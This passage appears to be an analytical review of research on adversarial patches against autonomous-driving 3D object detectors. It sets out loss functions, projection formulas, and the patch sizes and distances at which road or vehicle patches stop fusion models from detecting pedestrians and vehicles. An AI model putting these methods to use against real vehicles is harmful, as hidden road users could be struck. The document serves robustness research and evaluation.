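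A shared patch is weaker because a change that raises the loss on one object can lower it on another. Suppose that making one pixel redder raises the loss on a white van by 3 units and lowers it on a black taxi by 2. With separate patches, the attacker can make the pixel redder on the van and less red on the taxi, gaining 3 and 2 units, an average of 2.5. With a shared patch, the attacker must make the same change on both vehicles, so the best average gain is (3 − 2)/2, or 0.5. A per-frame patch can also exploit details specific to one frame, such as a shadow across a door or the exact lidar points that hit the car.

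Scene-constant patches fell between the two. At the 10% size, they did about 40% as much damage as per-frame patches on TransFusion and 49% as much on BEVFusion. A scene-constant pattern has to work at different distances and viewing angles, but only on one object, so it can still be fitted to that object's colour and shape. The comparison isn't exact, because scene-constant patches lie on the object's surfaces and may appear at a slant, while per-frame patches always sit flat at the centre of the object in the image. The same nominal percentage may therefore cover different numbers of pixels.

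Universal patterns can affect fusion detectors more strongly than these results show. Those that Park and colleagues used on AVOD, and Abdelfattah and colleagues on EPNet, hid between about half and two-thirds of the vehicles. Both teams optimised for a single class of object. Differences in the detectors, pattern size and length of the search could all have contributed to the stronger effect.

### Camera-only detectors under the same patches

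Zhu and colleagues ran all four attacks on five detectors that use no lidar. Three of them, BEVDet, BEVDepth and BEVFormer, build a bird's-eye-view map. FCOS3D predicts boxes from each image separately, and DETR3D uses transformer queries that sample the images directly. The table gives their mAP in per cent with 10% patches. The last column shows the multi-view baseline and the result with patches.

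| Detector | No patch | Per-frame | Category | Scene-constant | Multi-view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 29.8 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 6.0 | 21.3 → 8.5 |
| BEVDet | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 19.4 → 1.4 |
| BEVDepth | 33.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 23.5 → 1.9 |
| DETR3D | 34.7 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 27.3 → 1.3 |
| BEVFormer | 37.0 | 2.1 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 29.0 → 1.8 |

Per-frame patches left all five camera-only detectors with an mAP below 4%, so the lidar data protected the fusion detectors. But BEVFusion's mAP of 29.1% under the same attack is about what BEVDet, which uses no lidar, achieves on clean images.

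Sharing a pattern weakened the attack far less against these models. At 10%, category patches did at least 83% as much damage as per-frame patches on four of the five. The exception, FCOS3D, has identical entries for 5% and 10% in the paper, which may be a misprint. One reason for the difference from the fusion detectors is that mAP can't go below zero, so attacks of unequal strength give similar results once both bring it close to zero. Smaller patches avoid this problem. At 1%, category patches lowered BEVFormer's mAP by 3.8 points, compared with 24.3 for per-frame patches, so a shared pattern was also weak there. Larger category patches were strong against BEVFormer but still weak against the two fusion detectors. The unaltered lidar data may explain this, though no test isolated its effect.

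BEVFormer held up better than DETR3D against category and scene-constant patches, but slightly worse against per-frame ones. Zhu and colleagues think its memory of earlier frames makes a universal pattern harder to compute. They tested this by rebuilding BEVFormer without the memory. With 5% patches in the category setting, the original had an NDS of 35.9 and the rebuilt version 32.9. In the scene-constant setting, the scores were 35.0 and 30.3.

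Memory can also make a detector less robust. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) computed a new attack for every frame, and errors built up in BEVFormer's stored features. Averaged over several noise and patch attacks, the larger version of BEVFormer had an NDS of 14.5 with its memory and 15.9 without it. Its memory therefore seems to help mainly when the attacker has to keep the pattern fixed, as with anything printed.

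### Covering part of an object

A patch both adds a misleading pattern and hides part of the object. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a random or plain patch of the same size, which would have separated the two effects.

Xie and colleagues included this control in their tests of universal patches on camera-only detectors. Their patches were larger, at a scale of 0.3 relative to the object's image box. In one test, they applied a patch optimised on nuScenes to KITTI images, using the detector PGD. For objects of moderate difficulty, average precision fell from 54.5% to 44.4% with a random pattern and to 37.2% with the optimised one, so the random pattern alone produced more than half of the drop.

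The share of the accuracy loss caused by simply covering part of the image varied widely between detectors. On a small subset of nuScenes, FCOS3D's mAP was 23.8% with random patches and 7.2% with a patch optimised for it. For BEVFormer, the figures were 28.2% and 26.6%, so optimising the patch added very little to the loss.

Zhu and colleagues' results give a rough upper limit on how much the fusion detectors lost because patches covered parts of objects. Category patches and per-frame patches cover the same parts of the same objects. If the optimised category patterns did at least as much harm as a plain patch would have, covering accounts for at most 2.2 of the 20.7 points that TransFusion lost to 10% per-frame patches, and at most 7.1 of the 39.4 that BEVFusion lost. Most of the loss from per-frame patches would then be due to their patterns. The small losses from category patches are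 harder to interpret, and covering alone might explain TransFusion's.

### What a stronger attack might change

Zhu and colleagues ran a short search for their patches, using 20 steps where Xie and colleagues used 50. A longer search might have lowered the mAPs in the table further.

Their tests with faint noise give some idea of how much a longer search can matter. The noise could change every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. When they computed it in a single step, TransFusion kept an mAP of 61.4% and BEVFusion 50.6%. With ten steps and the same limit, TransFusion fell to 28.3% and BEVFusion to 7.5%. But the single-step attack is a particularly weak baseline, because one large step can overshoot. With a single step, a limit of 2 levels did more damage to both models than a limit of 8. Going from 20 steps to 200 on a patch might therefore strengthen the attack much less. Zhu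 and colleagues didn't report such a comparison for patches.

TransFusion's advantage in the mAP figures doesn't hold for every attack. The searches behind those figures targeted every object and every kind of error. When Cheng and colleagues instead optimised a patch to hide one particular vehicle, TransFusion's average detection score for that vehicle fell from 0.655 to 0.070, while BEVFusion-MIT's fell from 0.714 to 0.219.

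In other respects, the tests gave the attacker advantages that a real one would lack. Every scored object carried a patch at the same time, so the drops in mAP reflect the effect of patching whole scenes. Hiding one car completely with a single patch would barely change mAP over 6,000 frames. The attacker also had each model's weights, and Zhu and colleagues tested transfer between models only with faint noise.

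The patches were only added digitally to recorded images. The 3D projection reproduces perspective, but not lighting, printed colours or the camera's exposure. The paper also describes no step for hiding the parts of a patch that a nearer object would block. *SABER* later included such a step in its attack on camera-only detectors, using the outlines of nearer objects to erase the blocked parts of the rendered object.

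In all four settings, the patches were on the objects to be detected. The experiments therefore did not test whether a patch elsewhere in the image, such as on the road, would disturb BEVFusion more than TransFusion.

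## A patch on the road in front of the car

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a patch can hide objects without touching them. They computed a pattern for an area of road ahead of the car in a single nuScenes frame and left the lidar data unchanged. BEVFusion-PKU stopped detecting objects near the patch, but the patch did not affect DeepInteraction's detections. They then looked for a way to identify which parts of the image an attacker could use against any given detector.

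### Finding the pixels that matter

The direct method would be to pick a region, compute the most harmful patch for it, record how far the detection scores fall, and repeat this for every other region. Computing one patch can take hours, so this is impractical for thousands of regions. Cheng and colleagues instead optimise a single perturbation over the whole image, together with a mask that controls how much of it shows at each pixel. They minimise

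L_adv + λ × L_mask

L_adv = mean of f_scores(x′, l)²

L_mask = mean of M²

Here f_scores gives the detection scores for the altered image x′ and the ordinary lidar data l. The mask M blends the perturbation into the image by the same formula as for a patch, but it can take any value from 0 to 1 at each pixel instead of only 0 or 1. It comes from a grid of adjustable numbers m:

M[i, j] = ½ × tanh(γ × m[⌊i/s⌋, ⌊j/s⌋]) + ½

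The constant s is the width in pixels of the blocks that share one mask value, and γ controls how quickly the mask changes with m. Cheng and colleagues set s to 2 and both γ and λ to 1. With these settings, the mask value is 0.02 when m is −2, 0.5 when m is 0, and 0.98 when m is 2.

Showing more of the perturbation lowers L_adv but raises L_mask. The rate at which L_mask rises as a pixel brightens is proportional to the pixel's brightness in the mask, so each pixel settles where this rise balances the drop in L_adv. Suppose that showing more of the perturbation at one pixel on a pedestrian lowers L_adv eight times as fast as at one pixel on the road. If those rates stayed constant, the pedestrian pixel would end up eight times as bright, for example at 0.8 against 0.1. In a real network the rates change as other pixels change, so finding the final mask, which is the sensitivity map, takes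 2,000 steps, or about 1.2 hours for each frame and model.

The map also reflects how much weight the fusion step gives to the image. By the chain rule, the gradient of L_adv at pixel xᵢ is

∂L_adv/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ( Σₖ ∂L_adv/∂cₖ × wₖⱼ ) × ∂aⱼ/∂xᵢ

where aⱼ is an image feature, cₖ a fused feature and wₖⱼ the weight that connects them. A pixel therefore has a large gradient only if it changes an image feature, the fusion step gives that feature a sizeable weight, and the fused feature affects the scores. If any of the three is close to zero along every path, the pixel stays dark on the map.

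Researchers already had methods, such as Grad-CAM, for drawing heatmaps of the areas that a network's decision relies on. Cheng and colleagues argue that these heatmaps don't show which areas are vulnerable to attack. A detector that finds a pedestrian should rely mainly on the pedestrian's pixels, so the heatmap would highlight those. But the single-frame test had already shown that changing pixels on the road could make BEVFusion-PKU miss people.

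### From map to label

To label a detector, Cheng and colleagues compare the map's average brightness on objects with its average brightness everywhere else. They count as object area all pixels inside the boxes of objects that the model detects in the unaltered image. With A equal to 1 on those pixels and 0 elsewhere, a model is object-sensitive if

E[ Σ(M ⊙ A) / ΣA ] > 3 × E[ Σ(M ⊙ (1 − A)) / Σ(1 − A) ]

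and globally sensitive otherwise. E stands for the average over scenes, of which they used ten. A model with a mean brightness of 0.60 on objects and 0.15 on the background is object-sensitive, because 0.60 is more than 0.45. If the background were at 0.25, the threshold would be 0.75 and the model would be globally sensitive.

Four of the six fusion detectors (TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and PointAugmenting) were object-sensitive, as was the camera-only BEVFormer. The other two, BEVFusion-MIT and BEVFusion-PKU, were globally sensitive, and their maps were bright across roads and buildings as well as objects. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the image backbone is the cause. When they redrew the maps for DeepInteraction and BEVFusion-PKU with blocks 4, 8 and 16 pixels wide, the two models still differed.

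The paper shows the maps and the labels but not the brightness ratios, so it isn't clear how close any model came to the threshold of three. Because the rule is relative, a model at 0.90 on objects and 0.25 on the background is object-sensitive, even though its background is as bright as the globally sensitive model's in the example above.

Averaging over the whole background can also hide a narrow sensitive zone around each object. If the detector is sensitive to a strip of road beside a car but much less sensitive to the rest of the road, the sky and the buildings, the background average stays low. *SABER* gives some reason to expect such zones, at least in camera-only detectors. It describes an attack that places a computer-generated object next to a vehicle, near a bottom corner of its 3D box, and makes the detector worse at finding the vehicle. The object doesn't touch the vehicle, although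 it may cover part of it in the image from some angles.

### A check with small patches

A sensitivity map comes from changing the whole image, whereas a patch changes only part of it. To test whether the maps predict a patch's effect, Cheng and colleagues placed patches of 50 × 50 pixels in one frame, either on the road or on two pedestrians. For both DeepInteraction and BEVFusion-PKU, they optimized each patch for 5,000 steps to lower the scores of all objects in the frame.

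The results matched the maps. The road patch lowered BEVFusion-PKU's average precision (AP) for pedestrians but left DeepInteraction's unchanged. The patch on the two pedestrians sharply lowered their detection scores in both models. It had only a minor effect on DeepInteraction's overall AP, but in BEVFusion-PKU it also affected nearby objects.

The road result is the more informative of the two because a patch on the road doesn't cover any part of a pedestrian. The patch also had to work in only one frame, so DeepInteraction's resistance can't be due to the difficulty of making a universal patch. But the check covered only two of the seven models and a single frame.

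### One road patch at a traffic light

For the main test, Cheng and colleagues chose a nuScenes scene in which the recording car waits at a traffic light while other traffic and pedestrians move around it. They used the first 245 frames to compute one patch and the remaining 245 to test it. The patch measured 2 × 2.5 m and lay flat on the road 7 m ahead of the car. An earlier version of the paper, posted in April 2023, gives the size as 2 × 2 m and reports the same results for both BEVFusion models.

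To draw the patch in the camera image, they gave each of its pixels a position on the ground. If the patch isn't rotated, the pixel in column u and row v lies at

sideways position = q + W × (u/w − ½)

depth below the camera = g

distance ahead = d + H × (½ − v/h)

The patch is W metres wide and H metres long, and contains w × h pixels. Its centre is d metres ahead of the camera and q metres to the side, and the camera is g metres above the road. Dividing a patch pixel's position relative to the camera by its depth, as in Zhu and colleagues' projection, gives its place in the image. Caesar and colleagues list a 70-degree field of view and 1600 × 900 pixels for the front camera. With the camera 1.5 m above the road, the patch covers about 2% of the front camera's image and doesn't appear in the other five cameras' images.

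The attack was white-box, and its objective was to lower the scores of all detected objects. Each search ran for 1,000 steps of five frames each, or about 20 passes through the first half of the scene, and took about three hours on one GPU. The table gives mAP over seven classes and AP for pedestrians, both measured on the second half of the scene.

| Detector | Label | mAP, no patch | mAP, with patch | Pedestrian AP, no patch | Pedestrian AP, with patch |
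|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | Global | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.990 | 0.242 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | Global | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.989 | 0.337 |
| TransFusion | Object | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| DeepInteraction | Object | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| UVTR | Object | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| PointAugmenting | Object | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | Object | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.605 |

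The two globally sensitive models lost 57% and 38% of their mAP, while the other four fusion detectors barely changed. Pedestrians were among the worst affected classes. Their AP fell by 76% in BEVFusion-PKU and 66% in BEVFusion-MIT, although the lidar still measured them normally. Every other class lost accuracy too. In BEVFusion-PKU, AP fell from 0.453 to 0.136 for cars and from 0.991 to 0.239 for trailers. Road barriers were the least affected, falling from 0.898 to 0.611.

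UVTR's slight improvement came almost entirely from buses, whose AP rose from 0.704 to 0.786 according to the April 2023 version. The published table gives the starting value as 0.754, but only 0.704 is consistent with the mAP of 0.850. Among the object-sensitive models, the largest loss in any class was BEVFormer's 7% for pedestrians.

No test used a random or plain pattern on the road as a control. A control matters less here than for patches on objects, because a flat sheet on the road doesn't hide anything a detector needs to find. But any bold pattern might disturb the BEVFusion models to some degree, so the results don't show how much of the damage depended on optimising the colours.

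### Hiding objects and inventing them

The labels and the road test cover only attacks that hide objects. L_adv measures how far the scores of detected objects fall, so a pixel that could make the detector report a new object may not be bright on the map.

The distinction matters for BEVFormer, which found almost as many objects with the road patch at the traffic light as without it. But the road posters that Wang and colleagues optimised to create vehicles made a BEVFormer with a ResNet50 backbone report a false vehicle in 44.5% of attempts. The rate was 6.3% with a photograph of a real vehicle and 1.4% with a random poster, the same as with no poster.

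The comparison favours Wang and colleagues' attack, because they adjusted each poster to its scene and counted every box that scored over 0.1, while Cheng and colleagues required 0.3. Even so, road pixels clearly influence what BEVFormer detects. An object-sensitive label means that changing background pixels is a poor way to hide objects, but it is little evidence of whether changing them can create false ones.

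### What the fall from 0.824 to 0.353 covers

In their abstract, Cheng and colleagues report the fall from 0.824 to 0.353 and say that their attacks compromised all seven models. That fall is for BEVFusion-PKU alone, the worst affected model. Only the two BEVFusion models were vulnerable to the road patch, and the claim about all seven relies on patches attached to the object itself.

The figure also comes from a single patch made for the road as seen from a car standing in one spot, and tested on later frames from the same spot. People and vehicles moved between frames, and some in the later frames may not have appeared in the earlier ones, so the test shows that a patch can keep working as traffic changes. It doesn't show that the patch would work at another junction, or even from the next lane. These limits fit the attack that Cheng and colleagues have in mind, in which the attacker records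 a chosen junction in advance, computes a patch for it and lays it there.

The 245 test frames also amount to far fewer than 245 independent trials. Cheng and colleagues describe the scene as a clip of about a minute with 490 frames, but nuScenes scenes last only 20 seconds and have about 40 annotated frames. At the recording rates that Caesar and colleagues list, each camera takes 240 pictures in 20 seconds and the lidar completes 400 turns, so neither rate produces 490 frames. Whatever the explanation, most of the frames must have been a small fraction of a second apart, with nearly the same objects in nearly the same places.

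A single object can have a large effect on mAP because there are so few distinct objects and each of the seven classes counts equally, however many objects it contains. The fall in AP for trailers accounts for 0.107 of BEVFusion-PKU's total drop of 0.471 in mAP, and a single junction may have had only one or two trailers in view.

### The score cut-off

Cheng and colleagues also don't state whether they removed boxes scoring below 0.3 before computing mAP, but they call 0.3 the threshold for a valid detection, which suggests that they did.

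The order of these steps matters because AP normally depends on how boxes rank by score, not on the scores themselves. Suppose a detector finds ten pedestrians with scores of about 0.6, and a patch lowers all ten scores to 0.25. If no false box scores higher than 0.25, ordinary AP stays the same because the real pedestrians still rank first. But if the evaluation first removes every box that scores below 0.3, AP falls to zero.

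The results for cars are compatible with a cut-off that removes low-scoring boxes. Without a patch, all six fusion detectors had a car AP between 0.45 and 0.56, while the older PointPillars reached 0.684 over the whole nuScenes test set. A cut-off would lower AP if many of the cars were distant or partly hidden, but a junction with many such cars could also produce a low AP without one.

If the cut-off came first, the mAP figures measure detection as a driving system that ignores boxes below 0.3 would receive it, which is arguably more practical. They would then not be comparable with the standard mAP that Zhu and colleagues reported for patches on objects. With an mAP of 0.353, BEVFusion-PKU could also still have located many pedestrians correctly but scored them just under the threshold, and a lower threshold would include them. The contrast between the BEVFusion models and the other four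 doesn't depend on this, since all were evaluated the same way.

### Moving the patch further away

Cheng and colleagues also varied the patch's distance from the car, testing only BEVFusion-PKU. For these tests they enlarged the patch to 3 × 5 m, three times the area of the patch in the main test. The table gives the percentage of AP lost.

| Distance | mAP | Vehicles | Barriers | Pedestrians | Bicycles |
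|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 m | 64.8 | 31.7 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 100 |
| 7.5 m | 62.5 | 54.0 | 45.4 | 61.5 | 85.1 |
| 8.0 m | 70.5 | 83.9 | 49.3 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| 8.5 m | 71.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 65.8 | 100 |
| 9.0 m | 59.2 | 0.2 | 68.5 | 51.7 | 100 |
| 9.5 m | 8.6 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 0 |
| 10.0 m | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The patch removed more than half of the mAP at every distance up to 9 m and had little effect at 10 m. The paper reports an average loss of 56%, which excludes the 10 m result. The average over all seven distances is 48%.

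These mAP losses aren't directly comparable with the 57% from the main test, because here cars, trucks, buses and trailers form one group and mAP is the average of four values instead of seven. Grouping the main test's figures in roughly the same way gives a loss of about 52% for the smaller patch at 7 m, compared with 65% for the larger one.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the effect fades because a more distant patch covers fewer pixels. That can't be the whole explanation for such a sudden drop. The width of a flat patch in the image shrinks in proportion to its distance, and its length shrinks with the square of the distance because the camera also sees it at a shallower angle. The number of pixels it covers is therefore roughly proportional to

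W × H / d³

The number of pixels a patch on the road covers is roughly proportional to its area divided by the cube of its distance from the camera. For the large patch, this ratio falls by only 15% between 9 and 9.5 m, yet the loss of mAP drops from 59% to 9%. At 10 m the ratio is 15/10³, or 0.0150. For the smaller patch in the main test, at 7 m, it is 5/7³, or 0.0146. The two patches therefore cover about the same number of pixels, but the large one had almost no effect, while the smaller one more than halved BEVFusion-PKU's mAP.

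A score cut-off could turn a gradual change into a sudden one. If the patch holds most scores at 0.28 when it is 9 m away and at 0.33 when it is 9.5 m away, and the cut-off lies between those scores, those objects all reappear at once. The search may also have failed to find a good pattern for the two longest distances. The paper doesn't specify whether each distance had its own patch.

The April 2023 version swaps the results for 9.5 and 10 m, with almost no effect at 9.5 m and a small one at 10 m. The published order is more plausible because the effect fades steadily with distance. In both versions, the patch worked at 9 m and did little beyond it.

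### Erratic results for individual classes

The figures for individual classes change abruptly from one row to the next. Moving the patch from 8 to 8.5 m reduced the loss for vehicles from 84% to 3% and doubled the loss for barriers. At 9 m, vehicle AP rose by 0.001, according to the earlier version; the published table shows only the size of each change. Most of the bicycle figures are close to 0, 75 or 100%, perhaps because the scene had very few bicycles. Even where the loss is 100%, the detector may have found some bicycles, because AP is zero under the nuScenes rules if precision and recall are never both above 10%.

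Rotating the patch produced equally uneven results. Cheng and colleagues placed the 3 × 5 m patch 8 m from the car and rotated it on the ground by up to 15 degrees in either direction. The attack worked at every angle, cutting BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by between 48% and 70%. But the losses for vehicles and bicycles alternated between two patterns instead of changing steadily with the angle. At −15, −5 and 10 degrees, AP fell by about 45% for vehicles and 25 to 28% for bicycles. At −10, 5 and 15 degrees, it fell by less than 7% for vehicles and 100% for bicycles. The unrotated patch fits neither pattern, with losses of 84% for vehicles and 75% for bicycles.

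The angle itself is unlikely to cause this alternation. If Cheng and colleagues computed a new patch for each angle, the searches may have settled on different patterns, some better at hiding vehicles and others at hiding barriers and bicycles. The main test results also support this explanation. At 7 m, the small patch reduced AP for pedestrians by 76% and the large one by only 48%, while for barriers the reductions were 32% and 70% respectively. Cheng and colleagues give one result per setting, so the results don't show how much repeated tests with the same size, distance and angle would vary. The mAP figures are steadier because they average over the classes, which makes them the better guide to the strength of the attack.

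The range of distances also limits which cars the patch could affect. A car waiting at a red light 7 to 9 m behind the patch stays within the tested range until the light changes. A car approaching at 30 km/h crosses those two metres in about a quarter of a second, during which a nuScenes camera takes three pictures. The distance tests didn't go closer than 7 m, so they don't show how long the effect would last for a moving car. Cheng and colleagues did test an approaching car in a driving simulator, and they photographed a printed version of the patch from a tripod.

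## A patch on the vehicle to be hidden

The road patch at the traffic light had almost no effect on TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR or PointAugmenting. Cheng and colleagues also tried putting a patch on the vehicle they wanted to hide, which was driving ahead. This lowered the vehicle's average detection score by 69% to 89% in the six fusion detectors, with the largest percentage drop in TransFusion. Yet TransFusion kept most of its mAP when Zhu and colleagues patched every object in the nuScenes validation set. Both results can be true because the two teams patched different objects, searched for their patterns differently and measured different things.

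### One vehicle over 260 frames

The test scene comes from nuScenes and shows a vehicle driving close ahead of the recording car while the background changes. Cheng and colleagues computed a patch for each detector on the first half of the scene's 260 frames and tested it on the second half. The attack was white-box and left the lidar data unchanged. Each search ran for 1,000 steps of five frames, or about 38 passes through the first half, and was designed to lower the score of this one vehicle rather than the scores of everything in view.

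To draw the patch, they gave each of its pixels a position on an upright surface behind the vehicle. With the same symbols as for the road patch, the pixel in column u and row v lies at

sideways position = q + cos α × W × (u/w − ½)

depth below the camera = H × (v/h − ½)

distance ahead = d + sin α × W × (u/w − ½)

The angle α is 0 when the patch faces the camera squarely. For the road patch, the attacker chose d, q and α once. Here these values change as the vehicle moves, so Cheng and colleagues read them from the vehicle's annotated 3D box in every frame.

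The patch measured 1 × 1 m and covered about one-ninth of the vehicle's rear. If both figures are right, the rear has an area of about 9 m², which would fit a bus or a large truck. A typical car's rear is closer to 2.7 m², and the patch would cover more than a third of it. The formula also suggests a tall vehicle. It centres the patch at camera height, about 1.5 m above the road, so the top edge is at about 2 m, higher than the roof of most cars.

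The test frames come from later in the same drive and show the same vehicle, so they test whether the pattern still works when the distance, angle and background change, but not whether it would hide a different vehicle.

### Scores for the target and for other objects

The table gives the target's average detection score over the test frames. The fifth column is an upper limit calculated from the average, as explained below. The last column gives the mAP for other cars, buses, pedestrians and motorcycles, without and with the patch.

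| Detector | Score, no patch | Score, with patch | Drop | Most frames that could score 0.3 or more | mAP of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 89% | 23% | 0.921 → 0.923 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 83% | 37% | 0.964 → 0.965 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 79% | 63% | 0.963 → 0.963 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 76% | 56% | 0.956 → 0.958 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 76% | 59% | 0.954 → 0.955 |
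| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 69% | 73% | 0.965 → 0.968 |
| Average of the six | 0.728 | 0.156 | 79% | – | 0.954 → 0.955 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 90% | 32% | 0.578 → 0.571 |

With the patch, every detector's average score was below 0.3, the threshold that Cheng and colleagues use for a valid detection. A detector could still have found the vehicle in some frames. They don't report how many, but the average sets an upper limit. If a share s of the frames had scores of 0.3 or more, the average would be at least 0.3 × s, so s can't exceed the average divided by 0.3. TransFusion therefore missed the vehicle in at least 77% of the frames, and BEVFusion-MIT in at least 27%, although the true share for BEVFusion-MIT may be much higher.

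Cui and colleagues avoid this uncertainty in their tests on a traffic cone by reporting both the average score and the share of cases that fall below 0.3. They also define the score, as that of the best traffic-cone box within 1 m of the cone, or zero if there is none. Cheng and colleagues don't say how they matched boxes to the target, or whether they counted a box in the right place but with the wrong class.

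The ranking of the detectors is weak evidence about which is more robust, because it rests on one vehicle and one patch per detector and changes with how the drop is measured. Among the detectors that use lidar, TransFusion had the largest percentage drop, but UVTR had the largest absolute drop, 0.705 against TransFusion's 0.585. The finding that the attack worked on every design is more reliable. TransFusion's percentage drop was almost as large as that of BEVFormer, which uses no lidar data.

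The evaluation did not include a plain patch of the same size as a control. However, covering part of the vehicle is unlikely to explain TransFusion's result, because TransFusion keeps most of its accuracy even without any image features.

Detection of the other objects hardly changed, even in the two BEVFusion models, which are sensitive to pixels anywhere in the image. This is at least partly because the objective did not reward disturbing other objects. When Cheng and colleagues had optimised a patch on two pedestrians to lower every score in the frame, BEVFusion-PKU also became worse at detecting nearby objects. The table therefore shows that an attacker can hide one vehicle with little effect on the rest of the scene, but it does not show that BEVFusion confines the damage to the patched object.

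### Patch size and distance

Cheng and colleagues tested patches of three sizes against DeepInteraction in the CARLA driving simulator, with the target vehicle 5 to 15 m away. They computed the patches on one simulated scene and tested them on another. The table gives the target's average score, with the percentage drop in brackets.

| Distance | No patch | 1 × 1 m | 1 × 0.5 m | 0.5 × 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
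| 5 m | 0.711 | 0.074 (90%) | 0.081 (89%) | 0.146 (79%) |
| 6 m | 0.726 | 0.112 (85%) | 0.108 (85%) | 0.144 (80%) |
| 8 m | 0.682 | 0.105 (85%) | 0.137 (80%) | 0.191 (72%) |
| 10 m | 0.643 | 0.127 (80%) | 0.242 (62%) | 0.402 (37%) |
| 15 m | 0.655 | 0.146 (78%) | 0.480 (27%) | 0.626 (4%) |

At 5 m, all three patch sizes worked well. At 15 m, the largest still cut the score by 78%, while the smallest cut it by only 4%.

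Cheng and colleagues conclude that what matters is how many pixels the patch covers, and the figures fit this well. The number of pixels that an upright patch covers is proportional to

W × H / d²

A 0.5 × 0.5 m patch at 5 m covers as many pixels as a 1 × 1 m patch at 10 m, and the two cut the score by 79% and 80%, respectively. Both would be about 114 pixels wide in a full-size nuScenes front-camera image. Every patch that would cover more than about 9,000 pixels in such an image cut the score by at least 79%. Those that would cover around 3,000 pixels cut it by 27 to 37%, and the one that would cover about 1,450 pixels had almost no effect.

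At 15 m, the 1 × 1 m patch would cover about 5,800 pixels, or 0.4% of the front camera's image. The road patch that no longer worked on BEVFusion-PKU at 10 m covered about 2%. The detectors and objectives differ, but the comparison suggests that pixels on the target help hide it far more than pixels on the road.

With the smallest patch, the average score was above 0.3 at 10 m but below it at 8 m, so a car approaching from behind might detect the vehicle at first and lose it at close range. Cheng and colleagues point out that cars in congested traffic often follow each other at less than 8 m, and that a car waiting behind an undetected vehicle could hit it when moving off. They didn't test this with tracking software, which may keep an object in memory for a while after the detector loses it.

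### Why TransFusion kept most of its mAP in the dataset-wide tests

Zhu and colleagues' largest patches were 10% of the size of each object's image box, close to the one-ninth of the vehicle's rear in Cheng and colleagues' test. Of Zhu and colleagues' four settings, the most similar to that test is the scene-constant one, in which each object keeps one pattern throughout a drive. In this setting, TransFusion's mAP fell from 67.2% to 58.9%, a relative drop of 12%, whereas the target's score in Cheng and colleagues' test fell by 89%.

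Part of the difference comes from how far away the objects are. A patch that covers 10% of an object is large in the image only if the object is close. Zhu and colleagues patched all annotated objects, and Caesar and colleagues report car annotations as far as 80 m away. If the 10% refers to area, the patch on a typical car is about half a metre wide. At 40 m, it would be 15 pixels wide in the full-size camera image. A 1 m patch on a vehicle 8 m ahead would be 143 pixels wide and cover roughly 90 times as many pixels.

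In the simulator test, the smallest patch was also about half a metre, and it barely affected DeepInteraction at 15 m. If TransFusion behaves similarly, most patched cars in the dataset were too far away for the patch to lower their scores much. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because a pattern fitted to a single frame can have some effect with very few pixels. When Zhu and colleagues computed a new pattern for every frame, even patches of 1% lowered TransFusion's mAP by 4.7 points.

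The searches also differed in length and aim. Zhu and colleagues used 20 steps for each frame in their per-frame setting, while Cheng and colleagues used 1,000 steps for one pattern. Each of Cheng and colleagues' training frames entered the search only about 38 times, which narrows the gap. But those frames showed the same vehicle from similar positions, so a step that improved the pattern for one frame would often have improved it for the others. Cheng and colleagues' search also had a single aim, whereas Zhu and colleagues targeted every kind of error. Neither team repeated its test with the other's settings, so the effect of the search on the results is unknown.

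### A hidden vehicle that still counts in mAP

The two teams' measures can also give conflicting results for the same set of boxes, because AP depends only on how the boxes rank. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) notes that AP doesn't indicate which score threshold to use, although practical systems usually need one.

Suppose a detector places a correct box on each of the ten vehicles in a test set. The box on the target vehicle scores 0.655, and the other nine score above 0.3. The detector also produces five false boxes, with scores between 0.10 and 0.25. All ten correct boxes rank above the false ones, so AP is 1.

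A patch then lowers the target's score to 0.07, so software that ignores boxes scoring below 0.3 no longer receives the target. The AP calculation still counts the target's box as correct, but the box drops to fifteenth place. Ten of the first fifteen boxes are correct, which gives a precision of 0.67 at that rank. Under the nuScenes rules, AP falls only to about 0.96. If the evaluation first removed all boxes scoring below 0.3, the target would count as missed and AP would be 0.89.

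How much the low-ranked box adds to AP depends on how many false boxes rank above it. If there were none, AP would still be 1. If there were 90 or more, precision at that point would be 10% or less, and the box would add nothing because nuScenes leaves out that part of the curve.

This matters for TransFusion because its developers, Bai and colleagues, keep all 200 boxes it outputs per frame as final predictions, including those with very low scores. An average nuScenes frame contains 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians, so many of the boxes must be false, and a correct box with a score of 0.07 may rank above or below them.

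The dataset-wide tests patched every object, not just one in ten. If all ten vehicles in the example fell to 0.07 while the five false boxes kept their scores, AP would drop to roughly 0.45. If the false boxes' scores fell below 0.07, AP would stay at 1. TransFusion's mAP of 58.9% therefore indicates that many correct boxes still ranked above false ones, but it doesn't measure how many correct boxes scored above 0.3.

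Counting detected and missed objects at a fixed threshold would answer that question. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) gives such counts alongside mAP, for boxes that score at least 0.3 and lie within 2 m of a real object. Neither patch study gives them. The size of the patch in the image is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement, because the simulator test varied it directly. The scoring method certainly affects the results in principle, but the size of its effect in these tests is unknown.

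### What "resisted" can mean for TransFusion

The road patch hardly changed TransFusion's detections. TransFusion resisted patches on objects only in the sense that it lost less mAP than BEVFusion when every object in the dataset carried one. That average gives little information about a single vehicle close ahead with a large patch on it.

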